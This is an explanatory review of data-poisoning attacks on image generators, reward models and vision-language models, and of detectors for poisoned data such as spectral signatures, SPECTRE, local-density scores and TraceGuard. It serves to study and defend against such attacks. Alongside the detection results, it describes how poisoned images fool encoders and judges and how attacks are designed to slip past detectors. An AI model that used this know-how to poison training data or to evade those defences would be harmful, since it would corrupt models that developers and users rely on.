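Duan and colleagues tested whether safety filters on the generator's output could block the effects of poison that a developer had missed. They ran two filters, the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker and the inappropriate-image classifier Q16, on 256 pictures for each goal.

Q16 blocked 149 of the 159 bloody pictures, which reduced their share of all generated images from 62.11% to 3.91%, but it also blocked 43 of the 97 accident pictures without blood. Only a quarter of all the images got through, and 15.63% of those still showed blood. The Safety Checker blocked eight bloody pictures, which left their share of all generated images at 58.98%.

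For the other five goals, neither filter lowered the concept's share by more than 2.73 percentage points. A picture of a bald CEO or a strawberry is harmless, so this isn't really an error by the filters. Any harm comes from how often the concept appears. To look for such changes, a developer could generate many images from ordinary prompts before and after training and compare them. A rise from 5% bald CEOs to over 50% would be obvious in a few dozen pictures, but the developer would have to think of checking CEOs.

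### Why feature collision nearly failed in DPOison-VL

Feature collision, the simpler alteration, succeeded at most 12.5% of the time in Jian and Yang's tests. They suggest it did poorly because the answers in preference training carry finer distinctions than the class labels the method was invented for. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shadowcast also worked on a VLM that writes free text, and on the same photographs of Trump and Biden.

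If an altered photograph of Biden collided perfectly with one of Trump, the language model would receive Trump's vectors with "Biden" marked as the better answer. A real photograph of Trump with the answers swapped gives the same signal, and in their test that attack worked about as well as DPOison-VL. The collisions were therefore probably far from perfect.

One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues adjusted each picture over 2,000 steps, whereas Jian and Yang used 200 for their own method and give no separate number for the baseline. The encoders also differ, and some may be harder to attack within the same limit on pixel changes.

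An imperfect collision may work better in BadReward than in an attack on a VLM because the reward model compares two images, so the altered one only has to lie closer to the concept than the rejected one does. In a VLM's preference pair, both answers concern the same image. If the model still encodes an altered photograph of Biden as somewhat like Biden, training it to prefer "Biden" over "Trump" mostly reinforces the answer it already favors and has little effect on real photographs of Trump. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could measure how close the collisions were in both studies and check whether closer ones worked better.

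### If a model picks the winner

Some developers of image generators now use VLM judges instead of people to compare images. Duan and colleagues state that they did not test whether such a judge would choose the altered image, so BadReward's success with human annotators doesn't show that it would work in an automatic pipeline.

A judge whose encoder is unaffected by the alteration would process the pair roughly as people see it, as a good picture next to a bad one, and would probably choose the good one. The attack would then work as before. Adding more judges would not help, because they would all assess the picture's visible content correctly.

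The outcome is less certain if the judge's encoder resembles the one the attacker targeted, because the judge might then detect baldness in the picture of the CEO. It may still prefer that picture, since it fits the prompt and people chose openly visible concepts in 70.83% of pairs. Blood could make rejection more likely. The two clean reward models preferred the bloody accident in only 25.8% and 7.8% of comparisons, although the alternatives there were not deliberately poor. If a judge rejected the altered picture because of the blood, the pair would teach the generator to avoid blood, which is the opposite of the attacker's aim.

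Discarding pairs on which judges disagree would catch a poisoned pair only if the collision changed one judge's choice. Different judges can also make the same mistakes without any attack. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that two VLM judges from different model families both passed many of the wrong images that a third VLM had picked. An attacker might also use part of the permitted pixel change to raise the judge's score, though this would leave less of it for the collision. Changes of the same size raised the scores given by the judges that Wang, Pang and colleagues tested.

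Pipelines that always rank a real photograph above a generated image have no judge, so the outcome depends on the captioner that writes the prompt. If the photograph fools the captioner too, the prompt may mention the concept, such as baldness, and the generator would learn only to draw bald men when asked for them. If the captioner describes what a person would see, the result is close to one of BadReward's pairs. The trigger would also have to be a word that captioners commonly use, such as "cat" or "fruit", because few captioners would recognise a CEO from a photograph. The publisher would still need a large share of the photographs on that subject. No published experiment has tested this attack.

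## Spectral signatures as a test for poisoned pairs

BadReward's altered pictures look normal to people, but the alterations shift their embeddings, so a developer might still find them by looking for unusual embeddings. Spectral signatures, a well-known 2018 method of this kind, finds poison in sets of labelled pictures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it for models trained on program code. But preference pairs have no class labels, and nobody seems to have published a test of the method on them. *SAFER* (2025), a study of reward models, notes that most research on poisoned preference data demonstrates attacks, with little attention to detecting them.

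### How the method works

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, considered the classic backdoor attack, in which pictures of cars might carry one coloured pixel and the label "cat". Because only this mark suggests a cat, the classifier's embeddings of the marked cars share a strong component that its embeddings of real cats lack. The method looks for this component in six steps:

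1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Group the examples by label and take the model's embedding hᵢ of each one from a late layer.
3. In each group, subtract the mean embedding μ.
4. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the group varies most.
5. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

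The developer doesn't need clean data or a description of the trigger, but has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples a group might contain. The method removes 1.5 times that many examples from every group, because the developer doesn't know which group the attacker chose.

### Two small examples

In an invented group of ten examples, each embedding has only two coordinates. Four clean points lie at (0, 1), four more at (0, −1), and two poisoned points at (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0). Subtracting it moves the clean points to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0). The group varies most in the horizontal direction, so each point's score is the square of its new horizontal coordinate.

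If the poisoned points are at (1, 0) instead, the data varies less horizontally than vertically. The main direction is then vertical, and the poisoned points have a coordinate of zero along it.

| Poisoned points | Horizontal variance | Vertical variance | Clean score | Poisoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 16 |
| (1, 0) | 0.16 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

A developer who expects two poisoned points removes three. If the poison is at (5, 0), those three are both poisoned points and one clean one. If it is at (1, 0), all three are clean, so the poisoned share of the group rises from 20% to 29%. The main direction changes when the poison is √5, or about 2.2, from the centre of the clean points.

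### How far apart the groups must be

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poison is far enough from the clean data. Let ε be the poisoned share of a group, below one half, and let d be the distance between the mean embeddings of the clean and poisoned examples. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either set in any direction. The condition is

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

There is then a threshold with less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it.

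The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the examples above, σ² is 1 and ε is 0.2, so the condition requires d² to be at least 30. The poison at (5, 0) has a d² of only 25, but the method still finds it. The dependence on ε matters more in practice. If poison makes up 10% of a group, the guarantee requires a distance of about 7.7σ, and at 2% it requires about 17σ. A small amount of poison has little influence on the main direction unless it is very far from the rest of the group.

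Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training pictures in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to one class, which is 5% or 10% of the class but about 0.5% or 1% of the dataset. Across the eight attacks in their main results, at most seven of the 500 poisoned pictures survived the filter. With 250, none survived in four of the attacks, and 57 survived in the worst case. Before filtering, the attacks succeeded 74% to 99.9% of the time. After retraining, the classifier made the attacker's error at most one percentage point more often than a classifier trained on clean data.

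The method failed when the team applied it to raw pixels, so it depends on training to amplify the trigger. It tolerated some variety within a class. When the team merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class and poisoned it, the method removed every poisoned picture. However, a preference dataset is far more varied than a class containing two kinds of animal.

### SPECTRE

An experiment on real data gave a result like the second example above. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) changed one pixel in pictures of trucks and labelled the pictures as deer. With 500 poisoned pictures, the original filter cut the attack's success rate from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, the rate fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the filter had removed clean pictures and left the poisoned ones.

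Their method, SPECTRE, rescales the embeddings so that natural variation no longer hides the poison. It estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the clean data, using a procedure that limits the influence of outliers. (The covariance describes how much the embeddings vary in each direction.) It then replaces each embedding h with

z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

This step, called whitening, gives the clean data the same variance in every direction. Suppose the clean points in the second example also had a horizontal standard deviation of 0.1. The poison at (1, 0) would then be ten standard deviations from the centre horizontally, while the clean points would be about one standard deviation away vertically.

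A reliable estimate of the covariance requires far more examples than a class usually contains. In CIFAR-10, for example, each class had 5,000 pictures and each embedding had 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the directions with the most variation and automatically chooses how many. Keeping too few can discard the direction that reveals the poison, and keeping too many makes the estimate unreliable.

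SPECTRE also changes the score. A parameter α balances the squared distance from the centre, which counts all directions equally (α = 0), against the squared projection onto the main direction (α = ∞). Hayase and colleagues used α = 4, and SPECTRE cut the success rate to 0.2% or less for every pixel attack they tried.

SPECTRE also found poisoned pictures that had correct labels. These tests used pictures of deer that an earlier method had made hard to recognise, with a small patch in each corner. The classifier learned to rely on the patches. SPECTRE removed every poisoned picture in all nine tests. The original filter did so in two and found at most 22% of the poisoned pictures in the other seven.

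Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) later tested both filters on six attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, and spectral signatures did better than SPECTRE every time. In one test, where correctly labelled poison made up 5% of the dataset, the classifier correctly identified 41.9% of pictures with the trigger when no filter was used, 51.2% after SPECTRE and 85.6% after spectral signatures. The amount of poison may partly explain why Hayase and colleagues' results were different. In their tests, SPECTRE's advantage was greatest when there was little poison, and their largest attack used 500 poisoned pictures, while the smallest in the later tests used about 750.

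### Attacks designed to avoid separation

Both methods assume that training separates poisoned embeddings from clean ones. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found this separation in all six existing attacks they examined. They then designed two attacks to reduce it.

The attacker adds the trigger to some pictures without changing the labels. The classifier can no longer predict the target class from the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with other features of the picture. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker uses faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger after training. Different poisoned pictures get different parts of the trigger, which spreads out their embeddings.

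With 150 mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-10, spectral signatures removed 98% of the poison from an ordinary patch attack, but only 10% and 13% from two new attacks, one of which also used a patch. SPECTRE removed all of the poison from the ordinary patch attack and 7% from one of the new attacks, but none from the new patch attack, which still succeeded 94.8% of the time. Spectral signatures also discarded over 4% of the clean pictures in each test, while SPECTRE discarded 0.5% or less.

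The attacks became much easier to detect when they used about 1,000 mislabelled pictures. Qi and colleagues also found that someone who already knew which pictures were poisoned could draw a boundary that partly separated their embeddings from those of the clean pictures. The embeddings therefore still differed, but the detectors couldn't find the difference without that knowledge.

Poison that doesn't copy this design can also escape detection. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that, like BadReward's, have no visible trigger. Spectral signatures flagged 135 pictures in a class with 100 poisoned ones. The flagged pictures included none of the poisoned ones for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in the best case.

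Results for program code are similar. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tested spectral signatures on poison without an explicit trigger. The best F1 score, which combines the share of poison found with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.34 out of 1. This was with 20% of the data poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage.

### Whether a backdoor differs from an ordinary feature

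Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no detector can work without assumptions, because a trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and kept the correct labels. The training pictures were plausible, but a classifier trained on them tended to label pictures of other things "cat" when a hat was added.

A similar weakness can arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", because of the pictures that happen to be in that class. An algorithm that has only the dataset can't distinguish the hats, which someone planted, from the tennis balls, which nobody did. It has to assume something about the poison or the clean data, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

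A developer might reasonably reply that the origin of such a feature doesn't matter, since anything that controls a model so easily is a problem. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a similar view. They assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that adding a training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples with it more than would be the case for any other feature. If a natural feature is stronger, an attacker could use it as a more effective trigger, so there is no reason to flag the planted one instead. In all eight of their tests, removing the examples this approach flagged restored accuracy on pictures with the trigger to between 83% and 85%, close to normal.

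Measuring feature strength took 100,000 training runs per test, which is feasible for a small classifier but not for a VLM. The assumption also concerns triggers, which DPOison-VL does not have.

The argument seems even harder to avoid for preferences because they are partly a matter of taste. A hundred pairs that favour strawberries over other fruit could come from an attacker or from people who like strawberries. Information from outside the pairs, such as a record that one new account submitted them all, might show which.

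### What could replace the label

Tran and colleagues' attack falsely labels marked cars as cats, which puts them in a class where they are out of place. Preference pairs all have the same kind of label, so a developer would have to decide what to embed and how to group the pairs. The possibilities below are inferences from how the attacks work.

The simplest approach would be to embed the chosen output and treat the whole dataset as one group. BadReward's altered pictures of CEOs have embeddings like those of bald CEOs, which aren't unusual in a dataset that also contains landscapes, animals and cartoons. The main direction of variation in the embeddings would probably reflect the difference between such subjects. Detectors based on local density avoid this problem by comparing each example only with its neighbours.

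Subtracting the rejected output's embedding from the chosen output's would remove much of what the two have in common. In BadReward's pairs about CEOs, the differences should share a shift from hair to baldness, which might be easier to detect than the pictures themselves. DPOison-VL changes only the image in the question, so the difference between the answers' text embeddings is the same as in an unaltered pair.

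To find that kind of poison, the developer would need a vector that depends on the image. One candidate is the gradient of the DPO loss for each pair. Jian and Yang alter their images to push these gradients towards one target gradient, so the gradients of poisoned pairs may have a common component. Nobody appears to have tested whether this component is large enough to detect.

Grouping pairs by prompt would come closest to the original method. It could put all the pairs about CEOs together, which would raise the poisoned share ε of the group and make the separation condition easier to meet. But the share can become too high. If the main direction runs between the clean and poisoned means, which are a distance d apart, the average clean example is εd from the overall mean and the average poisoned example is (1 − ε)d from it. Once ε exceeds one half, clean examples tend to get the higher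 scores. In Jian and Yang's data, a filter applied to the pairs about car colour would probably remove the few honest ones.

The choice of model also matters. Tran and colleagues took embeddings from a model trained on the poisoned data, because training amplifies the signal. A frozen CLIP encoder has learned nothing from the preference pairs, so a closer equivalent would be embeddings from the trained layers of a reward model, or from the VLM after DPO.

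### Detectors tested on BadReward

Duan and colleagues tested six statistical detectors on BadReward's pairs. They left out spectral signatures and SPECTRE on the grounds that both methods assume the poison is mislabelled. This reason is only partly convincing, because both methods have found correctly labelled poison in classifiers' training data. However, that poison contained a visible patch, and BadReward's does not.

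Four of the detectors used embeddings, either of the chosen image or of the difference between the two images. For each, the team tried two methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the mean, taking into account how much the data vary in each direction:

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The other method, Isolation Forest, splits the data at random and treats an example as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest.

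The remaining two detectors used a reward model trained on clean pairs. Such a model should give an image a low score if it detects baldness that the prompt doesn't mention. One detector therefore flagged chosen images with low rewards, and the other flagged pairs in which the chosen image had little or no advantage over the rejected one.

The table gives each detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly picked poisoned pair gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly picked clean one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The last two columns show the percentage of poisoned pairs caught when the threshold wrongly flags 1% or 5% of clean pairs.

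| Data examined | Method | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen image | Mahalanobis distance | 0.808 | 6.4 | 23.8 |
| Chosen image | Isolation Forest | 0.417 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Difference between images | Mahalanobis distance | 0.529 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Difference between images | Isolation Forest | 0.389 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Reward of chosen image | Low reward | 0.657 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
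| Difference between rewards | Small or negative gap | 0.670 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

An AUROC of 0.808 can overstate how useful the detector is in practice, because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would discard half of the clean data. BadReward's images tend to be somewhat unusual, but a threshold that discards only 1% of clean images would catch few of them. Duan and colleagues point out that the poisoned images came from one generator, Flux.1, and the clean ones from 18 generators, so the detector may have partly detected Flux.1's style, which would inflate the AUROC. Taking the difference between the images, which seemed promising in theory, gave results close to chance with Mahalanobis distance and worse than chance with Isolation Forest.

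The best detector in the table, the Mahalanobis distance, resembles SPECTRE with α = 0 because it is the length of the whitened vector z. In all three tests where Hayase and colleagues compared values of α, α = 4 left less poison than α = 0. The full SPECTRE method might therefore do better on BadReward, especially with embeddings from a model that had trained on the poison.

If 2% of SPA-VL's 93,258 training pairs were poisoned, the dataset would contain 1,865 poisoned pairs and 91,393 clean ones. We assume that the detector would match its best result on this larger dataset, which is generous because SPA-VL's pairs consist of text answers about web images.

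| | 1% false positive rate | 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs caught | 119 | 444 |
| Clean pairs lost | 914 | 4,570 |
| Poisoned pairs left | 1,746 | 1,421 |
| Poisoned share afterwards | 1.9% | 1.6% |

At the stricter threshold, about nine out of ten flagged pairs would be clean. Human reviewers could not easily separate them from the poisoned pairs, which also look correct, so the developer would have to discard everything the detector flagged. At the looser threshold, the developer would lose nearly 4,600 clean pairs, and 1.6% of the data would still be poisoned. In Duan and colleagues' test of different poisoning rates, which used pictures that openly showed strawberries, the reward model's average bias towards strawberries had already peaked at a poisoning rate of 1.5%.

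## Filtering image-text data by similarity and local density

Most large web datasets have already passed through a simpler filter than spectral signatures, one that compares each image with its own caption. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which a CLIP model computes the cosine similarity of the image and the caption, and the builder drops pairs below a threshold such as 0.3. LAION-5B and the later DataComp-1B both used OpenAI's CLIP for this. The builders wanted better training data rather than security, but the filter also removes some kinds of poison.

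### Captions that don't match

The filter should catch a photograph of a dog captioned "banana". In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 19 attacks, discarding about 5% of the clean examples each time. It removed 97.4% of the poison in a patch attack like Carlini and Terzis's and all of it in a targeted attack. But it removed none in Shadowcast, where the altered photographs have correct descriptions, and it averaged 36.5% over all the attacks. A method that uses a VLM to check whether the text fits the image averaged 46.9%, but it discarded 23% of the clean examples and found only 14% of Shadowcast's poison.

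The filter removed 97.7% of the poison in the BadCLIP attack, but this result is doubtful because in another test in the same paper, similarity scores picked out only 2% of BadCLIP's poison while removing a similar amount of clean data. Even a high detection rate may not be enough to stop an attack. Against ToxicTextCLIP, which alters only captions, the filter removed 93.7% of the poison but lowered the attack's success rate by only 46 percentage points.

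This filter is unlikely to catch an attacker who keeps the captions accurate. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes hiding a logo in pictures so that an image generator learns to draw it unprompted. The edits barely change the CLIP score, so an attacker can start with pictures that score well and still have them pass. Attackers can also use false captions if they alter the pixels to mislead CLIP. Wu and colleagues got most of their false captions past a CLIP filter this way.

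LAION applied its similarity filter before publishing its lists, so the filter can't catch a picture that the buyer of an expired domain swaps in later. A developer who recomputed the similarities after downloading would probably remove pairs in which the new picture doesn't fit the caption. Unlike a hash check, this would keep pictures that a website had only resized.

A developer could filter preference pairs by comparing the image with the chosen answer. DPOison-VL's blue-car examples would pass because the answer "blue" is correct. The filter might catch some pairs with swapped answers, but the tests for CLIP-DPO showed that CLIP is unreliable on details.

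### If the filter has learned from bad data

A CLIP model makes a worse filter if its own training data is bad. Fang and colleagues trained filters on sets of 10 million image-text pairs, replacing more of the good pairs with unfiltered web data each time, and used each filter to select from another 128 million pairs. The filters' own accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as the share of unfiltered data rose. The datasets they selected got worse immediately and were soon only slightly better than unfiltered data. Fang and colleagues call this "poisoning", although nobody had attacked the data. The result suggests that a developer can't judge a filter by its ImageNet accuracy.

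Yang and colleagues, who developed SafeCLIP, found that after one pass of ordinary CLIP training, similarity no longer separated deliberately poisoned pairs from clean ones, because the model had learned to match the dog photograph with "banana". A developer therefore needs a filter that has not trained on the same poison, such as an older CLIP model.

### Removing duplicates

Some attacks repeat the same image many times. Carlini and colleagues poisoned CLIP with 1,000 copies of one photograph for each label, so keeping only one copy of each image would leave the attacker with a single poisoned example. The attacker could respond by cropping each copy differently, which would defeat exact matching but perhaps not a comparison of embeddings. Removing duplicates is much less effective against backdoor attacks, which usually put the trigger on many different photographs.

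It would also do little against DPOison-VL. Jian and Yang selected pairs rather than photographs, so the same photograph can appear in several poisoned pairs, each with its own alteration. At a 5% poisoning rate, the 614 pairs about car colour came from at most 232 photographs. Keeping one pair per photograph would leave at most 232 poisoned pairs, but it would also remove more than half of the clean data, because the 12,283 clean pairs share 5,392 images. The poison could still equal 4.3% of what remained.

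### Why poisoned images have distant neighbours

Huang and colleagues train a CLIP model on the untrusted data, then look for poisoned images by comparing each image's embedding with those of other images rather than with its caption. The embeddings of images with the same trigger are close together and far from all the others, because the trigger is a strong signal that has little to do with the rest of the picture.

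The method examines the data in random batches. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, the probability that the other 1,023 images in a batch of 1,024 are all clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. A poisoned image is therefore usually the only one in its batch, and its nearest neighbours are clean images some distance away, whereas a clean image usually has similar images nearby.

Let d(x) be the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) of an image q compares this distance with the same distance for each of its k nearest neighbours o:

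SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o)

A score near 1 means q's surroundings are about as crowded as its neighbours'. A much higher score means q is isolated.

Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) raises each ratio to a power:

DAO(q) = (1/k) Σ [d(q)/d(o)]^ℓ(o)

The exponent ℓ(o) is the local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how quickly the number of points around o grows with distance. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points along a line (ℓ = 1) and quadruples it on a plane (ℓ = 2). A given ratio is therefore stronger evidence of isolation where the dimension is high. SLOF is the special case in which ℓ is always 1.

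Here is an invented example with k = 2 and a local dimension of 3:

| Image | d(q) | d(o) for its two neighbours | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Clean | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.76 |

If three poisoned images lay close together, each would have the other two as its nearest neighbours. Their scores would be about 1, so the method would miss them.

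SLOF can fail when the poisoning rate is high. Huang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images and normally set k to 16. With 10% of the data poisoned, SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.63, but setting k to 256, more than the expected number of poisoned images in a batch, raised it to almost 1. Having more poisoned images than k doesn't fully explain the drop, though. At a 5% poisoning rate, a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, yet k = 16 still gave an AUROC of 0.999.

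### Detection rates

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), but could download only 2.3 million of its pairs because many links had expired. The table gives SLOF's results with two image encoders, ResNet-50 and the more modern ViT-B/16. "Clean flagged" is the percentage of clean images that the method flags at a threshold that catches 95% of the poison.

| Attack | ResNet-50: AUROC | ResNet-50: clean flagged | ViT-B/16: AUROC | ViT-B/16: clean flagged |
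|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 0.999 | 0.25 | 0.964 | 22.9 |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.971 | 11.2 | 0.715 | 79.1 |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture | 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.884 | 62.7 |
| One target image, no trigger | 1.000 | 0.06 | 0.985 | 5.7 |

DAO's results with ResNet-50 were almost identical. With ViT-B/16, the plain distance d(q) often worked better than either score. For the Hello Kitty trigger, it flagged only 0.07% of clean images. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training whatever encoder the developer wants.

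Even with a false positive rate of 0.25%, most flagged images are clean when poison is rare. If 0.01% of 2.3 million pairs were poisoned, the method would flag about 220 poisoned images and 5,700 clean ones. Losing those clean images matters little for web data. When Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and trained a new model, its accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The attack success rate fell below 1% in seven of nine tests, and to 10% and 15% in the other two. In the same comparison, SafeCLIP did nothing to stop the attack on a single target image, although it had stopped such attacks in Yang and colleagues' own tests.

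Li and colleagues got far worse results with this detector. It found only 4.8% of the poison in a patch attack while discarding 5% of the clean data, which is no better than chance. They used a subset of 100,000 pairs, and a CLIP model trained on so little data may have less useful embeddings. How they set the threshold may also have contributed, since the detector flagged nothing in three of the 19 tests. A developer can always remove the highest-scoring few percent instead.

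### What the scan of Conceptual Captions found

Scanning CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. This excludes training the CLIP model, which took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four GPUs. Because the method works in batches of fixed size, scanning time should grow in proportion to the dataset, so LAION-5B would take nearly four weeks on four GPUs.

Huang and colleagues also scanned CC3M without adding any poison, then looked through the images with the highest scores. Some were harmless placeholders with the message that the image was no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Someone who bought an expired domain could replace images in the same way for malicious purposes.

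The scan also found 798 similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They made up about 0.03% of the data, a larger share than many attacks need. To find out whether these pictures had created a backdoor, Huang and colleagues searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image to that caption. The pattern they found for their own model worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. A pattern for a model released by OpenCLIP and trained on the larger CC12M dataset worked on 98.9%.

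Such a search can find a pattern that fools a model even if there is no backdoor, so they repeated it for "great white shark". The two resulting patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of images. This supports their conclusion, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the search for the cake pattern started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random noise.

### The same detectors on DPOison-VL

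Jian and Yang tested three of these methods on their altered pictures of cars and traffic lights, using embeddings from two CLIP models released by OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of all poisoned images that were among the 10% of images each method flagged first. Random selection would find 10% of the poisoned images.

| Method | Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|
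| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DAO | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| SLOF | 8.46 | 12.93 |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the best result would mean finding about 79 of the 614 poisoned pairs, compared with 61 by chance.

The type of poison probably explains much of the difference from Huang and colleagues' results. A backdoor gives unrelated pictures a common feature, and training moves their embeddings into a separate region. DPOison-VL has no trigger. Its alterations change the gradient of the VLM's training loss, and the attack does not require an altered picture of a blue car to have an unusual CLIP embedding.

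The choice of model matters too. Huang and colleagues used a CLIP model that had trained on the poison and learned the trigger, whereas Jian and Yang tested models that had never trained on the altered pictures. Yang and colleagues found that training on poison makes caption similarity useless for detecting it, but such training seems to be what makes local density useful. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Jian and Yang separated the effect of the model from that of the poison.

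Two of the methods found far less poison than random choice would, which suggests that the altered images were in unusually crowded neighbourhoods. The attacker added hundreds of pictures of the same subject, some of them versions of the same photograph, which would explain the crowding. Near-copies would also lower the estimated dimension around them, which may be why DAO did so much worse than SLOF. A developer could instead remove images from the most crowded neighbourhoods, but this would also remove clean pictures of any popular subject.

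### Filtering by effect on training

DPOison-VL's pictures, questions and answers all look normal, and the harm comes from what the model learns from them. A filter for such pairs would therefore have to examine each pair's effect on training. *A Unified Framework for Task-Driven Data Quality Management* (2021) describes an early version of this idea for image classifiers. Its method ranks training examples by their value for the task, and it found 90% of correctly labelled poison after checking 75% fewer examples than competing methods.

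Jian and Yang used the score ψ to choose the most harmful preference pairs, but a developer could also use it to find such pairs. Suppose tests show that a trained VLM calls red cars blue. The developer could collect photographs of red cars, compute ψ for every training pair, and remove the pairs with the highest scores. This would take about one gradient per pair, which is comparable to the computation in a single pass through the training data.

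The developer should compute the scores with the starting model, because Jian and Yang found that the scores of their poisoned pairs fell after training, probably because the model had already learned from them. Ordinary pairs about blue cars should not score highly, since training on them caused almost no errors. However, nobody seems to have tested the score as a filter, and using it requires the developer to guess which mistake the poisoned pairs teach.

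Without a suspect, the developer would have to look for groups of pairs whose gradients point in similar directions, but the similarity could be weak. If each poisoned pair's gradient has a cosine similarity of c with the attacker's target gradient, and the gradients are otherwise unrelated, two of them have a similarity of about c². For c = 0.3, that is only 0.09, and unpoisoned pairs about the same question may have gradients more similar than that.

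TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues propose, starts from the same idea but avoids computing gradients. For one layer of a network, let hᵢ be the layer's input for example i and δᵢ the gradient of the loss at its output. The similarity of two examples' gradients is then a product:

gᵢ · gⱼ = (hᵢ · hⱼ)(δᵢ · δⱼ)

Two examples reinforce each other most if they have similar representations and change the output in the same direction. TraceGuard uses a frozen CLIP model to look for indirect signs of this. It checks whether images that are close together also have similar texts, whether a phrase recurs, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its neighbours better. It then combines several rankings and determines how much data to remove.

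Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. It found all of Shadowcast's poison, and the attack's success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%. However, its indirect signs are only a rough guide to influence. For one attack, their correlations with a gradient-based estimate of influence ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, even though the filter worked.

Other tests by Li and colleagues suggest that relying on TraceGuard would be risky. It removed 5% to 10% of each dataset that contained no poison, and 20% of a mixture of them. It found no BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four tested rates below 5%, the range in which DPOison-VL and BadReward mostly operate. In another attack, using two alternative phrasings cut detection from 100% to 12.7% without weakening the attack.

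TraceGuard also requires one text per image, so a developer would have to adapt it for preference pairs. Comparing image and text neighbourhoods might reveal little about DPOison-VL, because its chosen answers fit the pictures. Searching for recurring phrases could be more useful, because every poisoned pair about cars contains the question "What color is the car?" But clean datasets also repeat questions, and an attacker could vary the wording before altering the images.

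Some methods examine preference pairs directly, but only for text. *SAFER* describes using a reward model's internal features to find comparisons that have an unusually large effect on how the model treats safety. It contrasts this approach with earlier filters such as COBRA and fDPO, which rely on broader statistics and may discard unusual but valuable comparisons. A text-only reward model would produce the same features for a DPOison-VL pair whether or not its image was altered, so the method would need a reward model that also processes images.
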